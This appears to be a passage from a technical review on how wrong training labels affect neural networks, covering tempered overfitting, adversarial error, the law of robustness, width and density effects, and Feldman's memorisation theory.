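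The proof considers the average position of the mislabelled examples from one class. Because the classifier fits them all, this average must lie on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. Random scatter places the average about √(2r/η) standard deviations from the true centre of the class, so the boundary can be no farther from the centre than that. Some correctly drawn examples will therefore always fall on the wrong side.

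With more parameters per example, the boundary can be farther away, so a much larger model can avoid the harm. But the error the theorem guarantees is tiny. With r = 10 and η = 0.2, the distance is ten standard deviations, and far fewer than one example in a billion lies beyond it. The theorem shows that the error need not vanish, but it can't explain a visible loss of accuracy on ImageNet.

Another of their experiments also suggests that the ratio of parameters to examples is not the whole explanation. They flipped 10% to 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained ResNet-18 again. Validation accuracy rose, fluctuated and then fell sharply as the network fitted the noise, and it fell more steeply at higher noise rates. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, more than 200 for each CIFAR-10 training image. The earlier success on CIFAR-10 may have had more to do with its fairly clean labels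 than with the size of the network.

Their remedy was to stop training on examples whose labels disagreed with the network's predictions. In the CIFAR-10 run with 20% noise, they skipped any image whose given label differed from the network's current prediction, starting at epoch 132. On ImageNet, they skipped images whose label was not among the network's top five predictions, starting at epoch 89. Validation accuracy kept improving in both cases, while it fell in comparison runs that used every image. This is good evidence that fitting the skipped images caused the decline. It doesn't establish that the skipped ImageNet images were mislabelled, because the rule also discards unusual images with correct labels and images that show several objects.

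### Evidence that trained networks are tempered

Mallinar and colleagues tested whether the harm disappears with more data. They trained a wide ResNet to interpolation on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, animals against vehicles, with different noise rates and growing training sets. At each noise rate, clean test error levelled off above zero, and it levelled off higher when there was more noise. The network has about 36 million parameters, or about 900 per image in the full set of 40,000, so a shortage of parameters is unlikely to explain the remaining error. Experiments on the ten-class version and with another type of network gave similar results.

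They also tried a task with almost nothing to learn. The inputs were random points on a sphere in ten dimensions, and the correct label was always 1. They trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on up to 360,000 examples, until it fitted every label. When even a small share of the labels was flipped, the network failed to learn the constant answer.

Across the classification experiments, the limiting error was roughly equal to the noise rate, which is also the error of a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. The researchers had no explanation for this. In kernel regression, the extra error is usually a smaller fraction of the noise.

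Stopping training at the best epoch changed the results. On photographs of the house-number digits 0 and 1, the error of an early-stopped ResNet approached zero as data grew, even with substantial noise, while the same network trained to interpolation still showed tempered overfitting. In a simple regression task, networks were nearly optimal early in training. Their test error began to rise once their training error fell below the noise level, the point at which a model must start fitting noise.

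These experiments used moderately sized datasets, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether interpolating networks might be benign on other tasks. It is also possible to misidentify the category from a finite experiment. The Gaussian kernel looked tempered on MNIST, and in 1,000 dimensions it showed no sign of diverging with a million examples, although in theory it eventually will. But the evidence is enough to reject the general claim that overparameterised networks fit wrong labels harmlessly.

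### Adversarial errors near wrong labels

Even benign overfitting is harmless only for typical inputs. It can leave a classifier vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make the classifier give the wrong answer. The adversarial error at radius γ is the probability that the classifier is wrong on at least one point within distance γ of a new input. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, prove that fitting wrong labels can make this error very large even when ordinary test error is zero.

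Suppose the data fall into N equally common clusters of radius ρ, each containing only one class, and a fraction η of the training labels is flipped at random. With

m = (N/η) ln(N/δ)

examples, every cluster contains at least one mislabelled example with probability at least 1 − δ. Any other point in the cluster is at most 2ρ away from it. A classifier that fits every label is wrong at the mislabelled example, so its adversarial error at radius 2ρ is 100%. With 100 clusters, 1% noise and δ = 0.01, this takes about 92,000 examples. The classifier could give the right answer everywhere except at the mislabelled training inputs themselves, and its clean test error would then be zero. More data makes matters worse, because it adds more such points.

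The theorem holds for any interpolating classifier, whatever its size. It doesn't apply to a network that is too small to fit the noise, or to a large one whose training stops early. Sanyal and colleagues give an example in which adversarial error depends on the choice of features. The inputs lie close to whole numbers, and the label depends on the nearest one. A classifier that uses only the nearest whole number gives all inputs near that number the same label, so it can't fit the noise and ends up with no clean or adversarial error. A classifier that can treat a tiny interval around each mislabelled point separately can also have zero clean error, but if it fits all the labels, its adversarial error is at least 10%.

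The theorem is much weaker for data that don't form a few tight clusters. If covering the data took a million clusters, the same calculation would require 1.8 billion examples. Photographs therefore require experiments. Sanyal and colleagues found experimentally that networks trained to convergence on noisy labels were more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. They also found wrong labels in the standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets. Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs, failed to fit some of these labels, but also some unusual images with correct labels. The failure on correctly labelled images helps explain why adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on unperturbed images. They stress that label noise is only one cause of adversarial vulnerability, since networks are more vulnerable than the fitted errors alone would make them.

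*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves a stronger version of the theorem and finds that human labelling errors harm adversarial robustness less than uniformly random errors do. People mostly mislabel ambiguous images, so fewer typical images are likely to have a mislabelled image nearby.

### Why a smooth fit takes many parameters

A network can be less vulnerable if its output changes slowly as the input changes. The Lipschitz constant L measures this. It is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it, so a smooth function has a small L. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes far more parameters than merely fitting them. For n examples with d-dimensional inputs, any model with p parameters whose average squared training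 error is at least ε below the noise variance σ² must satisfy, up to constants and logarithms,

L ≥ (ε/σ) √(nd/p).

For an exact fit, ε = σ² and the bound becomes σ√(nd/p). When p is close to n, L must be of the order of √d. Keeping L constant as the dataset grows takes about nd parameters. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. Increasing a network from 1.5 million to 150 million parameters lowers the minimum L by a factor of ten.

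The proof starts with one smooth function chosen before seeing the data. In high dimensions, such a function has nearly the same value for almost all inputs, so it rarely matches a random label of +1 or −1. The probability that it matches all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², and rearranging this gives the bound.

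The theorem's main assumption about the data, called isoperimetry, is that smooth functions are nearly constant over it. This holds for normal distributions, spheres and mixtures of such shapes, but nobody knows how well it describes photographs. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that the proof needs isoperimetry because a standard probability bound decays too slowly for moderately smooth functions in high dimensions. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) considers the broad family of log-concave distributions, while Bubeck and Sellke's examples include only the "strongly" log-concave ones. The theorem also requires label noise and a limit on the size of the weights. Bubeck and Sellke show that this limit is necessary for three-layer networks. They left the two-layer case open, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026)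 addresses it.

They also compare the law with experiments on MNIST, though they call the comparison highly speculative. Digit images have 784 pixels but vary in far fewer independent ways, so the comparison uses an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which gives a requirement of about 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, accuracy under adversarial perturbation jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The estimate is rough, but it is much closer to these parameter counts than the few tens of thousands that would be enough just to fit the labels.

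According to the law, a smooth fit requires a large network, but a large network won't necessarily be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough for a smooth fit to exist, by placing a smooth bump of the right height at each training input, but ordinary training might find a much rougher function. A smooth fit also won't necessarily predict well. The function built from bumps fits the noise smoothly, but it outputs zero for any input far from all the training examples, so it doesn't capture the underlying pattern.

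Extra parameters also can't help where inputs with opposite labels are close together. If two inputs are a distance s apart and have labels +1 and −1, any function that fits both must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 2/s. This is why Sanyal and colleagues' result doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Their theorem concerns dense clusters of examples, while Bubeck and Sellke's smooth construction requires high-dimensional inputs that are all far apart.

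Early stopping avoids the lower bound, because the bound applies only once training error falls below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments from 2020 in which stopping early improved robustness. Choosing when to stop is harder. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) notes that earlier studies gave no exact criterion for when fitting the remaining noise stops doing harm, and addresses the question for kernel models.

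## When widening a network raises error under label noise

Widening a network sometimes makes its predictions worse when many labels are wrong, even though a very large network can in principle fit wrong labels smoothly. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found that test loss can rise again at the largest widths, after the second fall of double descent. They call this the final ascent, and use the same name when the loss reaches its minimum at an intermediate width and then rises. In the model they analyse, the rise occurs because extra width weakens the effect of a fixed regularisation penalty.

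### Random features with a ridge penalty

Each input in the model consists of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/d. The true label is a weighted sum of those numbers and has variance 1. The training label is the true label plus noise of variance σ². The network has two layers and no nonlinearity. The first layer has fixed random weights, so each of its p features is a random weighted sum of the d numbers. The second layer is trained on n examples by ridge regression with penalty λ.

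Xue and colleagues split the expected squared error, measured against noise-free test labels, into three parts:

error = bias² + clean variance + noise variance.

Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of many networks, each with its own training set and random first layer. Clean variance is how much individual networks' predictions vary around that average when labels are correct, and noise variance is the extra variation caused by label noise. Yang and colleagues (2020) had already shown that bias falls as width grows, while clean variance rises and then falls.

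To find the third part, Xue and colleagues let n, d and p grow without limit, with n growing faster than d. Only three ratios then matter: the width γ = p/d, the noise-to-sample-size ratio κ = σ²/(n/d), and the scaled penalty λ₀ = λ/(n/d). Their Theorem 3.1 gives the noise variance as

(κ/2) · [γ + 2λ₀ + 1 − (γ² + (3λ₀ − 2)γ + 2λ₀² + 3λ₀ + 1) / √(γ² + (2λ₀ − 2)γ + λ₀² + 2λ₀ + 1)].

The formula is easier to understand as an average over directions in the input space. The random first layer stretches some directions more than others. If it multiplies squared lengths in some direction by s, the trained network recovers a fraction

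h = s / (s + λ₀)

of the true pattern in that direction, and lets through the same fraction of the noise. The noise variance is κ times the average of h². The other two parts of the error add up to the average of (1 − h)², which is the error the network would have with clean labels.

The table applies these formulas with λ₀ = 0.05. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

| Width γ | Error with clean labels | Noise variance | Total error at κ = 0.64 |
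|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.506 | 0.42κ | 0.776 |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.71κ | 0.566 |
| 1.2 | 0.046 | 0.78κ | 0.548 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.91κ | 0.588 |
| 10 | below 0.001 | 0.99κ | 0.633 |
| Unlimited | 0 | κ | 0.640 |

Below γ = 1, the network has fewer features than input dimensions, so it misses some directions and extra width reduces its error a lot. By γ = 2, it recovers nearly all of the true pattern, and further widening mostly adds noise. However, the noise variance never exceeds κ, so even an infinitely wide network has an error only 17% above the minimum.

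More data make the rise even smaller. With 6.4 times as many examples, κ falls from 0.64 to 0.1, and if λ₀ stays at 0.05, the error reaches a minimum of 0.095 near γ = 2 and then climbs only to 0.100. The larger κ also corresponds to extremely noisy labels, since with ten examples per input dimension the noise would have 6.4 times the variance of the true labels.

### Why the noise does not average out

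In ordinary least squares with independent features, extra features past the interpolation threshold reduce the harm from label noise, because each one adds a new direction.

The features in Xue and colleagues' network are all mixtures of the same d inputs, so once p exceeds d, further features add no new directions. They only increase s, which makes λ₀ negligible relative to s and moves h towards 1. An infinitely wide network therefore gives the same predictions as plain least squares on the d inputs, and the noise variance of those predictions is σ²d/n, or κ.

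Because n is far larger than d, this network can't fit all the labels however wide it is, so it is not overparameterised in the usual sense. The theorem describes a penalty that loses its effect rather than a network that memorises wrong labels.

Simulations with d = 100 and 20 to 400 examples come closer to the overparameterised case. Xue and colleagues measured noise variances at a width of 10,000 with λ = 0.01.

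| Examples | Noise variance at width 10,000 | As width grows, noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.26σ² | rises, then falls |
| 50 | 1.0σ² | rises, then falls |
| 100 | 50.2σ² | rises |
| 200 | 1.0σ² | rises |
| 400 | 0.33σ² | rises |

Away from the peak at 100 examples, the values almost exactly match the least-squares formula for 100 features, as the argument above predicts. A final ascent can't occur where the noise variance falls at the largest widths. With 50 examples, the outcome depended on the penalty, since raising λ to 0.2 made the noise variance rise throughout. More data can therefore first make a final ascent possible and then make it smaller.

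### Experiments with image networks

Xue and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two-layer ReLU networks trained on MNIST, and in ResNet-34 and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They varied the width of ResNet-34 by changing the number of filters in every layer. For symmetric noise, they shuffled the labels of a fraction of the examples, so roughly a tenth of the shuffled CIFAR-10 labels stayed correct. The table lists results for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and the two-layer networks on MNIST. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classification.

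| Training images | Loss function | Weight decay | Noise | Final ascent in test loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | Squared error | 0.0005 | 20% symmetric | No (double descent) |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | Squared error | 0.001 | 20% symmetric | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | Cross-entropy | 0.0005 | 40% symmetric | No |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | Cross-entropy | 0.0005 | 30% systematic | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, 2,500 | Cross-entropy | 0.001 | 60% symmetric | Yes |
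| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | Cross-entropy | 0.001 | 60% symmetric | No |
| MNIST, 3,000 | Squared error | 0.001 | 60% symmetric | Yes |
| MNIST, 30,000 | Squared error | 0.001 | 60% symmetric | No |

At 20% noise, doubling the weight decay turned double descent into a final ascent. Larger samples removed the ascent on both datasets and reduced it in the vision transformer. In the runs with squared error, which splits into bias and variance, the variance changed as the theory predicts. With little noise, it rose and then fell as width grew, and with more noise it rose again at the largest widths.

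The loss function may also matter. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and a weight decay of 0.001, the ascent appeared at 20% noise under squared error but not at 60% under cross-entropy. However, the squared-error runs lasted 1,000 epochs and the cross-entropy runs 500, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function.

The systematic noise on CIFAR-10 relabels some trucks as cars, birds as aeroplanes and deer as horses, and swaps some cat and dog labels. It caused a final ascent at a lower noise rate than symmetric noise did, though the difference was not clear on CIFAR-100. Part of the reason may be that the errors are concentrated in five of the ten classes. Xue and colleagues define the noise rate as the fraction of the whole training set with wrong labels. Taken literally, a rate of 30% means that 60% of the images in those five classes are mislabelled, and even an ideal classifier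 trained on such labels would learn the wrong answer. If they instead flipped 30% of the labels in each affected class, as is common with this scheme, only 15% of the training set was mislabelled.

They also checked whether wider networks learn smoother fits. They trained convolutional networks of several widths to tell dogs from aeroplanes, and measured the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most each layer can stretch its input). This product is an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant. With correct labels, it fell as width increased, but with 40% noise it rose. Under Bubeck and Sellke's law, a smooth fit needs many parameters, but with the noisy labels ordinary training did not seem to use the extra parameters to make the fit smoother. The evidence is indirect, because the upper limit can rise when the Lipschitz constant doesn't.

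### How regularisation changes the comparison between widths

Stronger regularisation makes the final ascent more pronounced, which seems odd because it is a standard defence against label noise. The theoretical model explains this effect. The next table gives the total error at κ = 0.64 for two fixed penalties and for the best penalty at each width.

| Width γ | λ₀ = 0.05 | λ₀ = 0.5 | Best λ₀ for that width |
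|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.776 | 0.725 | 0.723 |
| 1 | 0.566 | 0.547 | 0.538 |
| 2 | 0.588 | 0.455 | 0.446 |
| 10 | 0.633 | 0.578 | 0.400 |
| Unlimited | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.390 |

Raising the penalty tenfold lowers the error at every finite width shown. The reduction is largest at γ = 2 and zero at infinite width, where any fixed penalty is negligible. The rise in error from its minimum to the infinite-width limit roughly doubles, from 0.09 to 0.19, because the minimum falls while the limit stays the same.

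The final ascent disappears from this model when each width gets its own penalty, as the last column shows. The error in any one direction is (1 − h)² + κh², which is lowest at h = 1/(1 + κ). The average error of any network is therefore at least κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.39 here. A narrow random layer stretches directions unequally, so no single penalty gives the ideal h in all of them. A very wide layer stretches them almost equally, so a penalty of λ₀ = κγ gives close to the ideal h in every direction. The right penalty grows with width, much as the best weight decay grew with model size in Kim and colleagues' language models.

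Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, prove a much more general version of this. Let E(n, k, δ) be the test error of random-feature regression with n examples, k features and ridge penalty δ. If n′ ≥ n and k′ ≥ k, then

min over δ of E(n′, k′, δ) ≤ min over δ of E(n, k, δ).

The result holds for nonlinear features, any target function and any amount of label noise with constant variance. It applies to an approximate formula for the error, which Simon and colleagues derived by treating the features as normally distributed. The formula closely matched experiments with 256 training examples, including random ReLU features on CIFAR-10.

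Simon and colleagues explain the benefit of width by treating a network with finitely many random features as a noisy approximation to an infinitely wide one. Adding features improves the approximation, but even the infinitely wide model needs regularisation if labels are wrong. In their kernel experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the house-number images, fitting the training data almost exactly gave the lowest test error when no label noise was added. After they added noise, the model with the lowest test error left some training error.

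The theorem concerns features drawn at random from one distribution. Under other assumptions, larger models are not always better. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) describes a linear example in which part of the true pattern depends on features the model lacks. In that example, error is lowest when the model has about as many features as there are examples, even with the best ridge penalty.

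Xue and colleagues used the same weight decay for every width within each curve. Their experiments show that widening a network without changing its regularisation can raise its test loss, but not that the best-tuned wide network is worse than the best-tuned narrower one. Nakkiran and colleagues tuned weight decay for each width but did not add label noise. Settling the question for deep networks requires experiments with both noisy labels and separate tuning at every width.

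Training methods designed for noisy labels raise the same difficulty. Xue and colleagues tested two of them:

- ELR (early-learning regularisation) pulls the network's predictions towards a running average of its earlier ones, which it made before fitting many wrong labels.
- DivideMix stops trusting labels that are probably wrong and uses those images as unlabelled data.

With ELR, a final ascent appeared on the full CIFAR-10 set at 40% symmetric noise. Without ELR, the loss showed no final ascent even with a fifth of the data and 60% noise. The ELR runs also used a lower learning rate and 120 epochs instead of 500, so ELR may not be the only cause. Xue and colleagues regard such methods as strong regularisation that helps networks of intermediate width most. On that reading, ELR can make the ascent more visible without harming wide networks, and someone who uses it may gain more by also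 trying a narrower network.

### Wide networks with fewer trainable weights

Xue and colleagues varied the number of parameters through density as well as width. Density is the fraction of weights that training can change. They picked the other weights at random before training and kept them at zero throughout. For a three-layer linear network in which only the middle layer is trained, they prove that a density of α has the same effect on error as raising the ridge penalty from λ₀ to λ₀/α.

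At γ = 10, λ₀ = 0.05 and κ = 0.64, the dense network has an error of 0.633. Keeping 10% of the trainable weights lowers it to 0.578, and keeping 1% lowers it to 0.402. The 1% network has a twelfth as many trainable weights as the dense network with γ = 1.2, yet its error is well below that network's 0.548. The number of trainable weights is therefore a poor guide to the harm from noise. But a dense network of the same width with a hundred times the penalty would have the same error as the 1% network.

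Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric label noise, varying either the weight decay or the density (the fraction of weights kept). Loss followed a U-shaped curve in both cases, but varying the density achieved a lower minimum. When they varied width and density together, wide networks with very few trainable weights had the lowest loss.

In the theoretical model, making a network wider and sparser with the same number of trainable weights lowers the error if labels are clean. With noisy labels, at κ = 0.64, the error is either lowest at an intermediate width or keeps rising as the network widens.

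Varying density instead of width also allowed a test on real label errors, because the main network for this test, InceptionResNet-v2, has a complicated design that is hard to narrow. The test used Red Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs in which some images come from web searches and show something other than their label. Some images were no longer available, so the actual noise rates were about 29% and 71%. At both rates, the lowest test loss occurred at an intermediate density. On CIFAR-10, an intermediate density also did best at 40% symmetric noise, but the densest networks did best at 20%.

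Other experiments with sparse networks suggest that the relationship is more complex than a single U-shape. He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Double Descent*, repeatedly removed 20% of a trained network's remaining weights and retrained it. As ResNet-18 became sparser on noisy CIFAR images, its test accuracy first fell, then rose and finally collapsed. *The Quest of Finding the Antidote to Sparse Double Descent* (2023) describes the same sequence. The first fall happens because removing weights brings an overparameterised network back towards the interpolation threshold. This fall occurred even when He and colleagues removed weights at random.

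The gains generally required removing more than 90% of the weights, so someone who removed half might conclude that sparsity makes label noise more harmful. More noise shifted the lowest accuracy towards denser networks and the highest accuracy towards sparser ones.

A further experiment shows that removing weights had limited the overfitting. He et al. took sparse networks trained on CIFAR-100 with 40% label noise, restored the removed weights with values of zero, and resumed training at a low learning rate. The restored networks moved away from the sparse solution and overfitted severely.

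### Effects on accuracy and the role of stopping time

Test loss can rise without accuracy falling. Suppose a network gives the correct class of an image a probability of 0.4 and a wrong class 0.6. If a wider network gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the cross-entropy loss on that image rises from 0.92 to 2.30 nats, but both networks misclassify it. Xue and colleagues define the final ascent by test loss and describe it mainly in those terms, so it is unclear from their results how much accuracy a user would lose.

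In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) pruned networks by repeatedly removing the smallest weights and retraining. On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, the best pruned version of VGG-16, a large convolutional network, had a much lower test error than the full network.

| Noise rate | Improvement from pruning VGG-16, in percentage points |
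|---|---|
| 15% | 5.2 |
| 30% | 16.1 |
| 60% | 34.6 |

Pruning adds training time as well as removing weights, so Jin and colleagues tested the two changes separately. Training the full network for as long as the pruned one left its accuracy 3.6 to 34.2 points lower under label noise. Narrowing the network without extra training came within 1.8 points of pruning. So a narrower VGG-16 must have been roughly 33 points more accurate than the full one at 60% noise.

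The smaller networks did better because they fitted fewer wrong labels. The full VGG-16 fitted wrong labels almost as closely as correct ones, with average training losses 0.03 to 0.13 nats apart. In the best pruned networks, the gap was 1.38 to 2.97 nats.

These results support using narrower networks under heavy noise, but they aren't direct evidence that error rises again after the second descent. Double descent alone can produce them if error in the second descent stays above its first minimum. A network too small to fit the noise then has lower error than every larger one, even though widening still helps past the threshold. Jin and colleagues also used standard training settings and didn't tune regularisation separately for each width.

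Sparse networks still have an advantage when training stops at the best epoch, but the pattern changes. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, He and colleagues found that the best accuracy reached during training mostly rose as they removed weights, with a slight dip near the threshold, then fell at extreme sparsity.

Larger models did better in other experiments, including Ma's with ResNet-18s trained from scratch and some on modular arithmetic. *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, the revised version of Wen and colleagues' paper, recommends larger models to counter label noise. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, Gu et al. (2024) propose that larger models help because an overparameterised network fits each mislabelled example among correctly labelled ones, which lets it separate the noise from the useful information.

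## How networks store wrong labels, and how size changes it

If large networks isolate each mislabelled example, as Gu et al. propose, then size should reduce the harm from wrong labels. But size might also increase the harm. A larger network may need fewer examples because it can learn from a single unusual one, which would also let it learn from a single mislabelled one.

### A rare bird and a wrong label

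Suppose a network learns to classify photographs of animals. Its training set contains one kiwi, correctly labelled "bird", and thousands of robins, one of which is mislabelled "mammal". Kiwis have hair-like feathers and no visible wings, so a network that had never seen one would probably classify it as a mammal. Both the kiwi's label and the mislabelled robin's therefore contradict what the rest of the data suggests. A network that learns from one photograph that kiwis are birds will also tend to fit the robin's wrong label, unless it can tell the two cases apart.

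Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measures how far a training procedure memorises example i by comparing training with and without it:

mem(i) = P(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained on all examples) − P(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained on all examples except i).

Here h is the trained network, xᵢ is the input and yᵢ is its given label, right or wrong. The probabilities account for random choices in training, such as the starting weights. If networks call the kiwi a bird 95% of the time when its photograph was in the training set and 10% of the time when it wasn't, its score is the difference, 0.85. If the figures for the robin's wrong label are 95% and 1%, its score is 0.94. A correctly labelled robin scores about zero, because networks can learn to classify it from the other robins in the training set.

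On average, the score equals the expected gap between accuracy on the training set and accuracy on new examples from the same source. A procedure with 100% training accuracy and 76% accuracy on new examples therefore has an average score of about 0.24.

### Why accuracy on rare cases may require memorisation

Feldman argues that accurate learning can require a network to memorise labels, including some that are useless or wrong. The argument has five premises.

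1. Each class is a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species photographed from different angles, and rare subpopulations make up a large share of the data.
2. The learner doesn't know in advance how common each subpopulation is.
3. It can't reliably label a subpopulation until it has seen at least one example from it.
4. Once it fits that example, it will usually give the rest of the subpopulation the same label.
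5. From a single example, it can't tell whether the subpopulation is common enough to matter or so rare that it will probably never come up again.

To get close to the lowest achievable error, a learner must therefore fit the label of every example that is the only one of its kind, even though some of these labels will never be useful.

The first premise is well supported by datasets with detailed annotations, in which the frequencies of object types and viewing conditions have long tails. The fourth premise is natural for nearest-neighbour classifiers, and Feldman shows that it holds for linear classifiers in high dimensions if the subpopulations are different enough. He argues only that it is likely to hold for deep networks.

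Feldman also calculates the cost of refusing to memorise. With n training examples, a learner's expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus τ for each lone example it fails to fit, where

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

and α is the frequency of a subpopulation. In words, τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. Suppose there are 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, and the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and τ is about 0.47/n. A learner that guesses among ten classes on these examples gets nine in ten wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to a lowest achievable error of about 15%.

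The fifth premise is essential. In another of Feldman's examples, half of the data comes from subpopulations with frequency 1/n and half from much rarer ones with frequency 1/n². A learner that could distinguish the two kinds could ignore the rarer ones with almost no increase in error. One that couldn't, and fitted only half of its training set, would have an error more than 13 points above the minimum.

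Label noise reduces the value of memorising a lone example but doesn't remove it. Feldman multiplies the extra error from not memorising such examples by κ, the probability that the given label is correct minus the probability of the most likely alternative. If the noise is symmetric and the learner has no other information about the label, κ equals s, the lead that determined the value of noisy labels with many classes. At 40% noise and ten classes, κ is 0.56, so the extra error in the example falls from about 7 points to 4. The learner should still fit all the lone examples, because it can't tell which are mislabelled.

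This explains why a network would memorise a mislabelled kiwi, but not why it would memorise the mislabelled robin. The network can learn the right label from thousands of other robins, and Feldman says that memorising a wrong label in such a case is unnecessary and can be harmful. He argues that networks do it anyway because developers tune their training methods on benchmark datasets, where aggressive memorisation helps because the few errors are mostly on unusual images. When researchers then flip labels at random, most of the errors fall on ordinary images, and the same methods fit those too. So a network does not have to fit every error to learn from rare examples, although networks trained with current methods tend to do both.

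### Measurements on images

Calculating the scores directly for 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For each image, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it.

About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3 with ResNet-50. High-scoring images were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones. Removing that 32% lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of images at random. The memorised images were therefore more useful than average, although 3.4 points is a small drop for losing a third of the dataset. The drop is also a net effect, because the removed images included mislabelled ones that may have been reducing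 accuracy.

A more specific test was to find pairs made up of a training image and a test image from the same class. The training image had to have a score of at least 0.25, and networks had to classify the test image correctly at least 15 percentage points more often when the training image was included.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images affected | 33 (0.33%) | 888 (8.88%) | 1,462 (2.92%) |
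| Affected by only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

When Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. This is strong evidence for the third and fourth premises, since a single memorised image often determines whether the network classifies a similar one correctly. Some pairs were near-duplicates, especially in CIFAR-100, but most of these had influences above 40 points, and more than 80% of the influences were below that.

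The experiment did not test network size. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet memorised similar images to ResNet-50, and the differences between them seemed to follow their accuracy. Feldman predicts that compressing a model will harm rare groups most, because it limits memorisation. Differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single example, offers related evidence. Feldman cites networks that reached 82.7% accuracy on photographs of house numbers with such training and 92.8% without it. But private training also adds noise to the updates, so lost memorisation may not explain the whole difference.

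Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that well-tuned regularisation, such as dropout, can make networks worse at fitting noise without reducing their accuracy on real data. This seems to be a counterexample, but Feldman replies that almost all the regularised networks still fitted the true training labels nearly perfectly while scoring at most 78% on test images, so they must have memorised many labels. Only two methods left some true labels unfitted, and with both, networks that were worse at fitting random labels also had lower test accuracy.

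Work on language tasks also gives the theory some support. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) claims to be the first paper to test it on them, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts research on language as further confirmation. The survey warns, however, that memorising errors may reduce accuracy when the noise rate is high. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features.

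### Telling a rare example from a wrong one

*SoK* (2023), another survey, repeats Feldman's point that mislabelled examples and useful rare ones are statistically indistinguishable during training. This is true of examples with no close neighbours in the training set. If an example has close neighbours, a network could in principle use them to detect a wrong label, and *Fisher Rank Inflation* offers evidence that mislabelled examples and useful rare ones affect training differently.

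The paper looks at gradients, which show how each example's loss would change the weights of the network's last layer. If a share p_k of the variation among these gradients lies in direction k, their effective rank is

exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k).

The effective rank is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and 50 if it is spread evenly over 50 directions. In ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, the effective rank rose while the networks were fitting wrong labels, then fell. It peaked at 29 with clean labels, 63 with 20% noise and 97 with 60%.

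The researchers then calculated how much each example contributed to the effective rank at its peak, with half of the labels wrong. The average contribution was 0.075 for wrong labels that the network had memorised and 0.005 for ordinary clean images. For the clean images with the highest loss, which stood in for rare or difficult ones, the average was slightly below zero. About 96 of the 100 largest contributors were mislabelled. In a separate run with human labelling errors, about 94 of the top 100 were mislabelled, although only 40% of all labels were wrong.

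So memorised errors differ from difficult images, but in this comparison the network had already fitted the mislabelled images and had not yet fitted the difficult clean ones. The experiment had no group of rare images whose correct labels the network had memorised, which would have been a better match for the kiwi. The method is also much better at finding a few errors than at sorting a whole dataset. Depending on the network and dataset, a randomly chosen mislabelled image ranked above a randomly chosen clean one only 60% to 81% of the time.

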